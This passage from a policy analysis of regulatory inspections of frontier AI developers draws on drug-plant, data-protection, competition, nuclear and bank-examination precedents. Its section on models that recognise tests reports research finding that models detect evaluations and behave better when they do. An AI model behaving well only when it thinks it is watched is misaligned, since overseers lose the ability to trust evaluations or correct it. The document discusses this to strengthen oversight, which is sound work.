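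Neither study compares surprise visits with announced ones. Zou found, like the experiment with fish vendors, that predictable checks can make things look better than they are. Barnett and colleagues found that even a surprise visit may improve conduct only briefly. The Californian inspectors also normally came without notice, so their success shows the value of an inspection but not how much of it came from surprise. The FDA's unfinished pilot is still the closest thing to a direct test.

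### Random or chosen targets

Random inspections aren't necessarily the best way to catch offenders, though researchers like them for measuring effects. In Gujarat, inspectors who were free to choose visited half of the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting and would have done even better with good data.

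Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US federal programme that assigned some workplace inspections at random. They found that each inspection cut serious injuries by about 9%, close to the Californian result. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Targeting those workplaces could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections.

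If a regulator inspects only the companies it suspects, a company that knows it looks safe can become careless, and officials won't find out that they misjudged it. Inspectors who choose their own targets can also spare a friend or single out a company that a minister dislikes. Some random visits limit both problems and give the regulator data to test its suspicions against.

The FDA uses two criteria to choose drug plants for routine inspection. For the 2020 fiscal year, it had about 4,200 plants on its list and enough staff for 1,500 routine inspections. It set aside 450 for plants it had never visited or had not visited in five years. The other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest risk scores. Sweeney told an industry audience that plants could no longer predict the date of a visit, "but at some point, we will come," according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

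Keeping a promise to visit everyone uses up staff time, however. After the pandemic, overdue plants made up more than 80% of the routine inspections the FDA planned for 2022, up from 30% two years earlier, according to GAO. That left far fewer visits for other plants with high risk scores.

### A dozen companies instead of thousands

An AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer, since there may be only a dozen. Its officials would still have to choose what to examine at each one, such as which models, teams and weeks. The evidence on targeting applies to these choices too, though nobody has tested it on them.

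Suppose a developer has 40 internal models and its engineers used five of them before the safety team had tested them. If officials check the records of ten models at random, they have a 78% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the engineers did this with only one model, the chance is 25%. Officials could improve their chances by starting with the most capable models or those the developer rushed. They might choose five models this way and the other five at random, so that the developer can't tell which records it could safely neglect.

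It would be harder to measure whether inspections of AI developers work than it was to measure the effects in any of these studies. Levine and colleagues had hundreds of workplaces and many injuries to count. Suppose each of twelve AI developers had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, or about one disaster every eight years among them. If inspections reduced that risk by 9.4%, the expected number of disasters in a century would fall from 12 to about 11, a change too small to detect even with a hundred years of data.

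Regulators would therefore have to count more common failures, such as late tests, alerts that nobody read and days when monitoring software was off. They would be assuming, plausibly, that fewer of these failures mean fewer disasters, but a company could reduce all three while building a model that nobody knew how to control. An average improvement of 9% would also be disappointing if most of it came from careful companies becoming slightly more careful.

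An unannounced inspection adds little when a developer keeps access logs that it can't edit, but some of its other records can be backdated, like the paper forms at the Ranbaxy plant. A manager can write a note in June saying that the safety team discussed a test result in March, and officials may believe it unless the system stamps the note with the real date. Officials could look for such notes on a surprise visit and check the access logs on an announced one.

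The hospital study suggests that officials should also be wary of what they see during a visit. Engineers who know that an inspector is in the building may read every alert that week. The inspector would learn more by counting the alerts that went unread the month before.

AI inspectors could also become too dependent on the company's own explanations. In China, the FDA has usually relied on translators supplied by the plant it inspects, and has worried that it can't judge their competence or check that their translations are complete. It has designed a separate pilot with independent interpreters. An official who can't read code would similarly depend on a company's engineer to explain a log. The regulator could send someone who can read code, but such people are expensive.

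### Models that recognise tests

Inspectors of AI developers, unlike inspectors of drug plants, must deal with a product that may react to the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company with an odd name or a temptation that looks too convenient.

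Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examining Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had depended partly on treating the situation as a test, so the ordinary results made it look somewhat safer than it was.

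An unannounced inspection can stop a company from connecting officials to a more cautious model or adding special filters the night before. But the model responds to the text it receives, and an artificial question looks just as artificial when the company did not expect the visit. Even if officials hide their identity from the company by posing as ordinary customers, the model may still detect the test from their questions.

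Whether a model recognises a test can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but only once in 10,000 when it recognises a test. If officials gave it 1,000 tasks and it took them all for ordinary work, they would have about a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it recognised them all as tests, the chance would fall to about 10%, so most such inspections would miss behaviour that occurs in everyday use.

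Officials can make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks with the original, untidy files. This helps for a while, but newer models may notice subtler clues that they are being tested. Without a real power grid, it is also hard to build a realistic test of whether a model would attack one.

Records of what the model did when nobody was testing it may be a better source, serving the same purpose as Zou's satellites. At the rate in the example, a million ordinary tasks would contain about 1,000 cases of the dangerous behaviour, and the arrival of inspectors could not change what the model had already done. Someone would still have to find those cases. The company may also have deleted the records or promised its customers not to keep them, and the conversations may contain private information that officials have no good reason to read. Records of the company's own staff using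 an internal model raise fewer of these difficulties.

Officials could also repeat Anthropic's experiment by suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. They would need access to the model's inner workings. The European Commission can demand this access under its rules on evaluations, but a tester with an ordinary account does not have it. Changing a model's internal activity can also affect other behaviour, so officials would have to show that the altered model still resembled the one people use.

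## Cambridge Analytica and the legal limits on entry without notice

In March 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, searched the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The company had known for at least four days that officers wanted to come. It had bought data on about 30 million Americans, which an academic had collected through a Facebook personality quiz, and used it to predict how they might vote. The case led to calls for faster powers of entry, but courts in Britain, the United States and the EU all limit what officials may do when they arrive at a company's premises.

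### Sixteen days

Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the ICO normally had to demand access in writing and wait seven days before a judge could grant a warrant. The company must also have unreasonably refused, and it had a right to be heard by the judge. The judge could waive these steps if the case was urgent or a warning would defeat the purpose of the search.

The ICO demanded access to Cambridge Analytica's records on 7 March and got no reply by its deadline, according to Research Live's *ICO seeks warrant for access to Cambridge Analytica systems*. On 17 March the Observer published a whistleblower's account of how the company had obtained the data. Two days later Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said live on television that she was seeking a warrant (Simmons & Simmons' *Facebook Cambridge Analytica and the ICO* (2018) gives the date, and Channel 4 News' *Court decision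 on Cambridge Analytica* (2018) mentions the broadcast).

Meanwhile, Facebook had begun its own search of the premises. It stopped at the request of the ICO, which feared the search could compromise the investigation. Facebook was itself under investigation, and the ICO later fined it £500,000, the maximum under the old law.

The warrant took a day longer than planned, according to DW. A High Court judge granted it on the evening of Friday 23 March, 16 days after the ICO's written demand. Officers entered at 8 pm, less than an hour later (BBC's *Cambridge Analytica offices searched over data storage*), and stayed until 3 am. The ICO then got a second warrant and searched other premises linked to the company.

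### What the delay may have cost

Officers took away phones, laptops, servers, financial records and other papers, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). They also found passwords on Post-it notes on the office walls. At one location they found disconnected, physically damaged servers, and specialists tried to recover the data component by component. The whole investigation covered many organisations and gave the ICO 700 terabytes of data to examine, some of it handed over voluntarily.

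Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica destroyed evidence during the four days after Denham's announcement. In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described two earlier rounds of deletion. In early 2016 the company's staff searched its servers for the Facebook data so they could delete it. In April 2017 they ran scripts to remove more of it from databases and backups, at about the time the chief executive, Alexander Nix, certified to Facebook that all of it had been deleted. The ICO has not said when the servers were damaged.

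The investigators learned about the deletions partly from staff emails discussing them, so a hurried purge in March 2018 would probably have left some trace too. But a careful person could have removed a few files without emailing anyone about it. The company had also been planning to move its data abroad to avoid the ICO's scrutiny, but it went out of business first. An AI developer with data centres in several countries could move its logs much more quickly.

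Examining the evidence took far longer than getting the warrant. The ICO reported its final conclusions in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the search, and Denham wrote that little in the material had changed her office's initial understanding. A fine would have been of little use by then because the company had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, in May 2018. The ICO did prosecute the company for failing to give an American professor the data it held on him, and the Insolvency Service had Nix disqualified as a director for seven years.

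### Assessments without notice

Parliament was already considering a new data protection law when the search took place. The following Monday, Jo Stevens MP asked in committee why the warrant had taken more than four days, but the chair ruled the subject out of order (Hansard's *Draft Data Protection (Charges and Information) Regulations 2018 Debate*, 2018). The minister had just confirmed that the government was reviewing the Commissioner's powers. Denham wanted to be able to act much sooner, and the chair of another parliamentary committee called for the ICO to have the power to search data companies (DataIQ's *Denham*).

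The Data Protection Act 2018, which took effect that May, lets the ICO send a company an "assessment notice". The notice can require the company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, let them watch how it processes personal data, and make staff available for interview. A company normally has time to appeal before it must comply, but if the matter is urgent, the ICO can shorten that period to seven days.

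The ICO can also require access without warning, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of data protection law or an offence under the Act. The notice must describe the suspected breach and explain why seven days would be too long, and it can't cover a home. The company can ask a court to cancel the urgent deadline, and it doesn't have to reveal legal advice about data protection. The maximum fine for disobeying the notice is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and destroying evidence to frustrate an assessment is a crime.

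An assessment notice does not authorise officers to enter by force. If the company refuses entry, the ICO has to ask a judge for a warrant, though the refusal itself is now a ground for granting one. A company with something to hide could therefore still delay the inspection by a few hours, but it would risk a large fine.

The ICO does not appear to have published how often it has used the no-notice power. Denham later told a House of Lords committee that having the power was helpful, according to a UK Parliament transcript, but that is little evidence of how much it achieved. Ordinary assessment notices can be slow. The campaign group Leave.EU and the insurer Eldon appealed against theirs, lost, and appealed again, and the ICO had still not completed the audits when it wrote its final letter.

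The ICO still uses warrants for surprise searches. On 29 July 2026 it searched business and residential premises connected to five companies suspected of sending 170 million marketing texts, according to CIR Magazine's *ICO executes UK-wide raids over nuisance marketing*. A warrant can cover homes and lets officers use reasonable force and seize equipment, so it may still be the better tool against people likely to resist. Neither power would have helped with the hypothetical developer that tested its coding model two weeks late, unless it had also mishandled personal data.

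### The American warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection. The owner asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Court ruled 5–3 for the owner.

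That ruling still allows officials to inspect firms at random and unannounced, provided they first explain their plan to a judge. An inspector does not need evidence against a particular firm to get this kind of warrant, called an administrative warrant. The inspector only has to show that the agency chose the firm under a neutral plan, and the judge can decide without telling the firm.

For some "closely regulated" industries, officials do not need a warrant at all. In New York v. Burger (1987), police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without one and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search, six to three. It reasoned that people who enter a heavily regulated trade can expect less privacy, but set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

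1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law is certain and regular enough to do the job of a warrant, which means telling owners what to expect and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) made the exception look much narrower. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down, five to four, because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before facing punishment. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have recognised others, including drug manufacturing, which a federal appeals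 court accepted in 1981.

### Burger applied to a frontier developer

A frontier developer would first argue that its industry is not closely regulated. The Court did not consider Los Angeles hotels closely regulated, even though they needed licences, paid special taxes and had to follow hygiene rules. AI developers face fewer rules. They need no licence to start work, and the three state laws mainly require disclosure and, in Illinois, an audit.

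The government would answer that danger matters more than the age of the rules. The Court in Patel stressed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. One can hardly say the same of models that have accidentally broken into other companies' systems. The government's best authority is probably Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a case about mine inspections, in which the Court observed that if only long-regulated industries counted, a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power could never qualify. But those inspections rested on a detailed federal statute, and no comparable statute exists for AI, so a developer would probably win on this point today.

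The government would easily meet the condition of a substantial interest, even if a developer argued that catastrophic risks from AI are speculative. In Burger, the Court accepted reducing car theft as a substantial interest.

Necessity is harder to show. Officials could argue that a company can switch on safeguards such as monitoring software within minutes, much as the Court in Burger accepted that stolen parts pass quickly through a junkyard. The developer would reply that a judge can grant a warrant in secret, so officials could request one without losing the element of surprise. That reply is stronger for AI than for most industries. If officials visited each of twelve developers four times a year, they would need 48 warrants, which would hardly burden the courts. Evidence in protected access logs would also survive a short wait for a warrant.

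Whether the last condition is met depends on how Congress writes the law. The mining statute in Dewey required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and set out the standards inspectors were to check. If a mine owner refused entry, the government had to go to court instead of forcing its way in. Congress could write similar rules for AI developers, with a fixed number of visits and a list of the records officials may see. But supervision works partly because examiners can follow up on whatever looks odd, and a law that allowed this might not limit their discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. Inspections would therefore be harder to defend under Burger the more they resembled bank examinations.

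### How Congress could settle it

The safest course would be for Congress to authorise unannounced inspections and require an administrative warrant if the company refuses entry. Officials would give a judge a neutral plan, such as visiting every developer twice a year on randomly chosen dates. They could also add visits based on suspicion. This would satisfy Barlow's without anyone having to decide whether AI is closely regulated.

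Congress could also make access a condition of a licence, as it is for nuclear plants. A company that accepts the licence has in a sense agreed to the visits. But courts sometimes refuse to let the government make people give up a constitutional right in return for a permit, so a developer might still object to a condition that allowed unlimited searches. A contract is a simpler way to get consent. A developer that sells models to the government could agree to inspections as a term of the sale, though it could also decide not to sell.

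Using private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would not necessarily avoid the problem. In a 1989 case about drug tests for railway workers, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment can apply to private companies that carry out searches at the government's instigation. A live connection to a developer's logs might not avoid the problem either. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their hosts every month, because the companies had a privacy interest in the records and the demands were too broad. Regular access to an AI developer's logs would be easier to defend if the law limited it to certain records and let the company challenge a demand.

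### Surprise inspections in EU competition cases

EU officials have much more experience of surprise visits in competition law, where the European Commission looks for evidence of cartels and abuses of market power. EU law allows the Commission to inspect without a warrant, but if the police have to force entry, the Commission must first get a national court's permission where national law requires it. Before each inspection, the Commission must adopt a decision that states the subject and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the possible penalties and the right to go to court. Inspectors usually hand over the decision when they arrive.

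In January 1987 the German chemical company Hoechst refused to let inspectors search its offices and kept them out until April. It later had to pay 55,000 ecus, the forerunner of the euro, at 1,000 for each day of refusal. In Hoechst (1989) the Court of Justice upheld the inspection decision but recognised a general protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities. In Roquette Frères (2002) the Court explained how far a national judge may check for such abuse before authorising force, and Article 75a of the AI Act closely follows that ruling.

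The Commission also needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it adopts an inspection decision. In 2017 it inspected several French supermarket groups, partly on the basis of earlier interviews with their suppliers. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions because the Commission had not properly recorded those interviews.

No court has yet decided whether the AI Office would need similar grounds under Article 75a. A company could argue that legislators borrowed the powers from competition law, so the protections in that law should also apply. The Office could reply that it is checking products, and that product inspectors have always made routine visits. The answer will determine whether random inspections of AI systems are possible.

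Inspectors must also keep to the subject of their inspection. In March 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over its prices for electricity. It had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals, and they also collected documents about the terminals. The Commission used those documents to justify two more inspections. In Deutsche Bahn (2015) the Court of Justice annulled the decisions ordering them, because the inspectors should not have known about the second complaint while they searched for evidence about electricity prices.

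Inspectors can't use a document they find by chance directly as evidence of an unrelated breach, but the Commission may open a new case and ask for it again. In the Dublin example, the AI Office could therefore probably use the engineer's email about an untested model as a reason to send a formal request. That request could be open to legal challenge if the Office had told the inspectors beforehand to look for such emails.

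EU competition law protects a company's correspondence with outside lawyers about its defence, but only if the lawyers are entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. It does not protect letters from American lawyers or a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers. If a developer in San Francisco asked its legal department whether a late test broke the law, that exchange would not be protected. If there is a dispute over whether a document is protected, inspectors can put a copy in a sealed envelope until the Commission, and if necessary a court, has decided.

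### Searching the computers

Competition inspectors now spend much of their time searching computers. They can ask the company to block an employee's email account, disconnect machines from the network and give them administrator access. They then run their own search software on laptops, phones and servers, and on cloud accounts that staff can open from the premises. They may keep the devices until the visit ends, and the company receives a list of what they copied.

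People still try to delete evidence during inspections. In 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances, which makes scents and food flavourings, deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors noticed and recovered them, and the European Commission fined the company €15.9 million. In 2008, the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal that inspectors had placed on a door to protect documents overnight.

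If there is too much data to examine on site, European Commission inspectors can copy it, seal the copy in an envelope and continue the search in Brussels. The company's lawyers may attend when the inspectors open the envelope and search the data. The Court of Justice upheld this practice in 2020, rejecting an argument by Nexans, a cable manufacturer, that the law allowed inspections only at a company's premises. The Commission may move the search only if doing so makes it more effective or spares the company excessive disruption. It must also repay the company's extra costs if the company makes a justified request.

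This would be useful at an AI developer, but inspectors would still have to decide what to copy. Copying the 700 terabytes that the ICO collected would take about eight days at a gigabyte per second, and a large developer may hold far more. Inspectors interested in a late test could take only the access logs and the test files for a few models. They would need to know where those were, and a court might object if they instead copied everything and looked for a breach afterwards.

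### Searches of companies that develop AI

The best-known search of an AI developer's premises took place on 3 February 2026 at the Paris offices of X, the social media platform. X belongs to the same group as xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. The Paris public prosecutor's office (2026) reported that cybercrime prosecutors ordered the search and that a gendarmerie unit took part, with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The prosecutors used criminal powers, not powers under the AI Act.

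The investigation had begun in January 2025 after two reports about X. Prosecutors widened it after further reports that Grok had led to the spread of Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes on the platform. AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse* (2026) reported that the investigation was still preliminary at the time of the search. The law firm DDG writes that investigators wanted data on content moderation, technical information on X's algorithms, material linked to Grok, and internal documents about who made decisions. The prosecutors do not appear to have published what they found.

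Prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and summoned employees as witnesses that week. Musk did not appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). On 6 May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. The alleged offences include complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, unlawful processing of personal data, and denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. The Paris public prosecutor's office (2026) asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Formal investigation comes before any trial, and no court has found that any of them broke the law.

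The case shows that officials can already enter an AI company's offices if they suspect a crime. But a criminal search is a poor substitute for an inspection. Skipping a promised safety test is not normally a crime. Prosecutors also have to gather evidence that can prove guilt, whereas an inspector can tell the company to fix the problem. As with the hypothetical Dublin office, many of the people who could explain how Grok works were presumably in California.

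Officials have used a regulatory power of inspection at least once. On 29 July 2025 Italy's competition authority, with help from the financial police, inspected Meta's Italian subsidiary because it suspected Meta of abusing its market power by building its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp. The authority was concerned with harm to competitors, not with the assistant's safety (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). That December it ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded rival chatbots from WhatsApp (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). It had added those terms to the case only in November, so the order may have had little to do with what its officials found in July.

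## Protecting trade secrets and model weights during inspections

Officials who lawfully enter an AI developer's offices may see secrets worth billions of dollars. Companies fear that officials will disclose those secrets to rivals or the public, that hackers or spies will steal them from the regulator, and that the government will use what it finds for some other purpose, such as a tax case. Each fear calls for a different safeguard, because an official's promise of confidentiality does not stop a hacker, and a secure computer does not stop a regulator from passing a document to the tax office.

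### The secrets most at risk

Model weights are the easiest secret to lose completely. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company could not undo the theft.

A training method may be short enough for an inspector to remember, such as the mixture of data that made a model good at mathematics. Restricting where inspectors may work next therefore protects it better than a ban on copying. Unreleased plans, such as a launch date or the size of the next training run, lose their value within months, but until then a rival could respond to them and an investor could trade on them. Lists of unrepaired security holes are also sensitive, because a thief could use them to reach the developer's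 other secrets.

Inspectors seldom need to copy the weights, which contain no record of what the staff did. To catch the hypothetical company that tested its coding model two weeks late, they need only a few kilobytes of data: the date of first use, the date of the tests and perhaps a list of users. The company could redact the log columns that show what the engineers were working on. Testers looking for dangerous abilities may need to work with the weights, but they can often do so without moving them.

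### Inside the centrifuge halls

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants have dealt with secret technology for decades. These plants spin uranium gas in many centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Power stations use low-enriched uranium, but the same plant can make highly enriched uranium for bombs if its pipes are rearranged. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, therefore needs to see the centrifuge halls. However, the centrifuge design is a commercial secret and would also help other countries build a bomb.

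In the early 1980s, six countries involved in centrifuge enrichment agreed with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, on a compromise called "limited-frequency unannounced access". *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked at the time. Inspectors visited the centrifuge halls 4 to 14 times a year, on dates the country could not predict, and typically asked to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities.

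The inspectors generally follow an agreed route. They look for undeclared equipment that could feed uranium in or take it out, and for pipes that connect groups of centrifuges in a new order. They can also measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. Two hours would be plenty of time to switch monitoring software back on, but probably not to rebuild a centrifuge hall's pipework and clean up the traces.

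Inspectors look for changes by comparing the hall with an album of reference photographs. The album stays at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities, so the inspectors can't take the pictures home and the plant can't secretly replace them. Plants generally don't allow surveillance cameras in the halls. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors do not need to see the most sensitive parts, the rotors and bearings, which normally sit inside a casing.

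These visits can confirm that the plant's layout matches its declaration and that there is no sign of highly enriched uranium, but they can't show whether the country has a secret plant elsewhere. The IAEA aims to detect within a month any production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Fourteen visits a year average one every 26 days, which fits that aim. Four visits a year leave gaps of about three months, so the IAEA would have to rely more on traces and its other inspections. Some countries also refuse visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so plant operators know inspectors won't come at those times.

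Countries that have accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, must let inspectors request access to any place on a nuclear site. These countries may ask for managed access, which lets inspectors confirm a fact under agreed limits without learning related secrets. A plant might cover a display that reveals how fast its centrifuges run. The country has to declare in advance what it wants to protect and why, and the limits must still let inspectors do what they need to reach a credible conclusion. If a plant conceals too much, the IAEA can take the matter to its board, and it usually clarifies the limits and visits again.

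The IAEA's protocol with Britain, published by the UK government (2018), requires the agency in return to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to keep its visits to the minimum needed for its purpose.

An AI regulator could use managed access for narrow questions. To find out whether staff used any model before it was tested, officials could watch an engineer run a search that returns only model names and dates. They would need to know that the search covered every model, and a model is easier to hide than a hall full of centrifuges. Managed access suits a bank-style examination less well, because examiners looking for anything odd can't say in advance which details they need.

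### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides in order to sell them. It went to court after Congress changed the law to let the EPA disclose much of this data and use it when assessing other companies' products. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure took that property depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

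| Date of submission | What the law promised | Does disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of secrecy | No |
| Between the two dates | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| After 30 September 1978 | Secrecy only within limits stated in the law | No |

Even before 1972, it was a crime for an official to leak a trade secret without authority, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not guarantee secrecy to companies that submitted data. When Monsanto submitted data after 1978, it knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its products. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could have a claim because Congress had given it reason to expect secrecy, unless the law's arbitration procedure fully compensated it for the lost value.

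Congress could therefore avoid most disputes over AI secrets by stating the terms before developers hand anything over. Letting examiners read about training methods would probably not be a taking of property if the law forbade them to publish the details. A law that allowed officials to publish the methods would be riskier, especially since American developers need no licence and so get nothing comparable to Monsanto's registration in return. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

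The Monsanto ruling also covers the use of one company's data to assess another's product, even if the public never sees the data. This is relevant to Wills's suggestion that AI supervisors could spread good safety practices from one developer to others. An examiner who described one company's secret technique to its rival could do as much harm as a leak. The law could allow examiners to share safety methods but not training methods, though some techniques serve both purposes.

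A developer whose secrets were stolen from a regulator would probably get little help from the *Monsanto* ruling, because the government would not have chosen to disclose them.

### What banks tell their examiners

American law protects communications between banks and their examiners as confidential supervisory information. Examination reports, ratings and related letters belong to the agency, and a bank generally may not publish them without permission, even to defend itself. The Freedom of Information Act exempts them from public requests. In lawsuits, courts also recognise a "bank examination privilege", which protects the examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. A judge can override the privilege for a good enough reason.

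Bank examinations are kept secret partly to encourage frank answers. If a bank expected its answers to come out in a shareholder's lawsuit, it would have its lawyers write them. Secrecy also helps prevent panic, since news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank that might otherwise have recovered. A separate federal law lets a bank show its examiners a confidential memo from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold it from others. AI developers don't appear to have this protection, so their lawyers would have good reason to refuse to show inspectors such memos.

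Secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge the supervisors, so it protects lenient examiners as well as weak banks. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and shareholders learned of the many unresolved supervisory findings against it only after the collapse, from the Federal Reserve's review. In the dispute over Goldman Sachs, outsiders could hear how examiners talked about the bank only because one of them had secretly recorded the meetings.

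AI developers have a weaker claim to this much secrecy. Disclosure can't cause a run by their customers, as it can at a bank, and an unsafe model may endanger people who have no dealings with the company. Examiners still need frank answers, so a law could keep their notes and interviews confidential but require the regulator to publish each serious finding once the company had fixed the problem, or after a year if it had not. Publishing only totals, as the Federal Reserve does, would reveal less, though with only a dozen developers readers might guess which company was in trouble.

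### The breach at the OCC

In 2025 American banks learned that hackers had used an account with administrator privileges to read the email of the OCC, which supervises national banks, for well over a year. According to a letter that SIFMA (2025), a securities industry group, and three other trade groups sent to the Treasury secretary, the hackers probably gained access in roughly May 2023 and could read about 148,000 emails. Tech Monitor, citing Bloomberg, gives June 2023 and more than 150,000 emails. The OCC learned of the breach from Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes and reported unusual activity on 11 February 2025. The OCC shut the hackers out the next day.

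In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". On 8 April, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in examinations. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, acknowledged "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Six days later, the OCC (2025) confirmed in a letter to bank chief executives that the hackers had accessed information supplied by banks, and said it was still checking for customers' data.

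The emails may have contained even more sensitive material. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses and the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. The OCC had not told banks whether the hackers had obtained any of this.

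JPMorgan Chase, BNY and Bank of America stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Sagalow (2025). Citigroup did not, and a source told Banking Dive that the bank had not been in the habit of emailing classified information. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, told Bloomberg that the banks' response signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". But the OCC's on-site examiners kept their access to bank information. A regulator with examiners inside a company can therefore keep working when the company no longer trusts the regulator's email, which is a reason to have resident examiners apart from what they overhear.

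The trade groups' letter asked regulators to delete the most sensitive files they held and let banks keep such data on their own systems. Examiners would read it on site, or on bank computers that limit downloading, copying and printing. The groups also wanted agencies to report breaches to affected firms within 72 hours, while banks have 36 hours to report serious incidents to the OCC.

The banks also wanted to reduce their workload. SIFMA and the other groups complained of an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. Their advice to hold fewer copies is still sound, but they went too far in proposing that firms could redact open vulnerabilities and details of weak controls, because a security examiner is there to review them.

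### Laptops at Amazon

Federal Reserve examiners took no copies when they visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019 to check the backup systems of its cloud business, which stores data for banks. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, calls a 2019 visit to Amazon's cloud business the first formal examination of a cloud provider.

The examiners read some documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, according to Singh (2019), a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*, in The Daily Beast, adds that an Amazon employee stayed with them. Banking Dive reported that when the Federal Reserve later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the Fed would store and use them, who would see them and for how long. These were fair questions given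 the OCC breach, but a company can also use such questions to delay, and the examiners had no copies to work from while they waited for an answer.

Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee was breaking into data that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud, exposing the details of 106 million people. The examiners did not know about the break-in, and there is no evidence that they would have noticed it if they had had copies of the documents. Their visit was about backups and did not cover Capital One's data.

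### What EU law promises

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Trade secrets are not protected where EU trade secrets law makes an exception, for example for a person who exposes wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

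These duties address all three of the companies' fears, but the one on security is vague. Protection that is "adequate" for a hiring tool's sales records would be far too weak for the weights of a frontier model, which a foreign intelligence service might try to steal. The duty to delete also limits later supervision, because officials who destroy a developer's test records after closing a case can't compare them with its records three years later.

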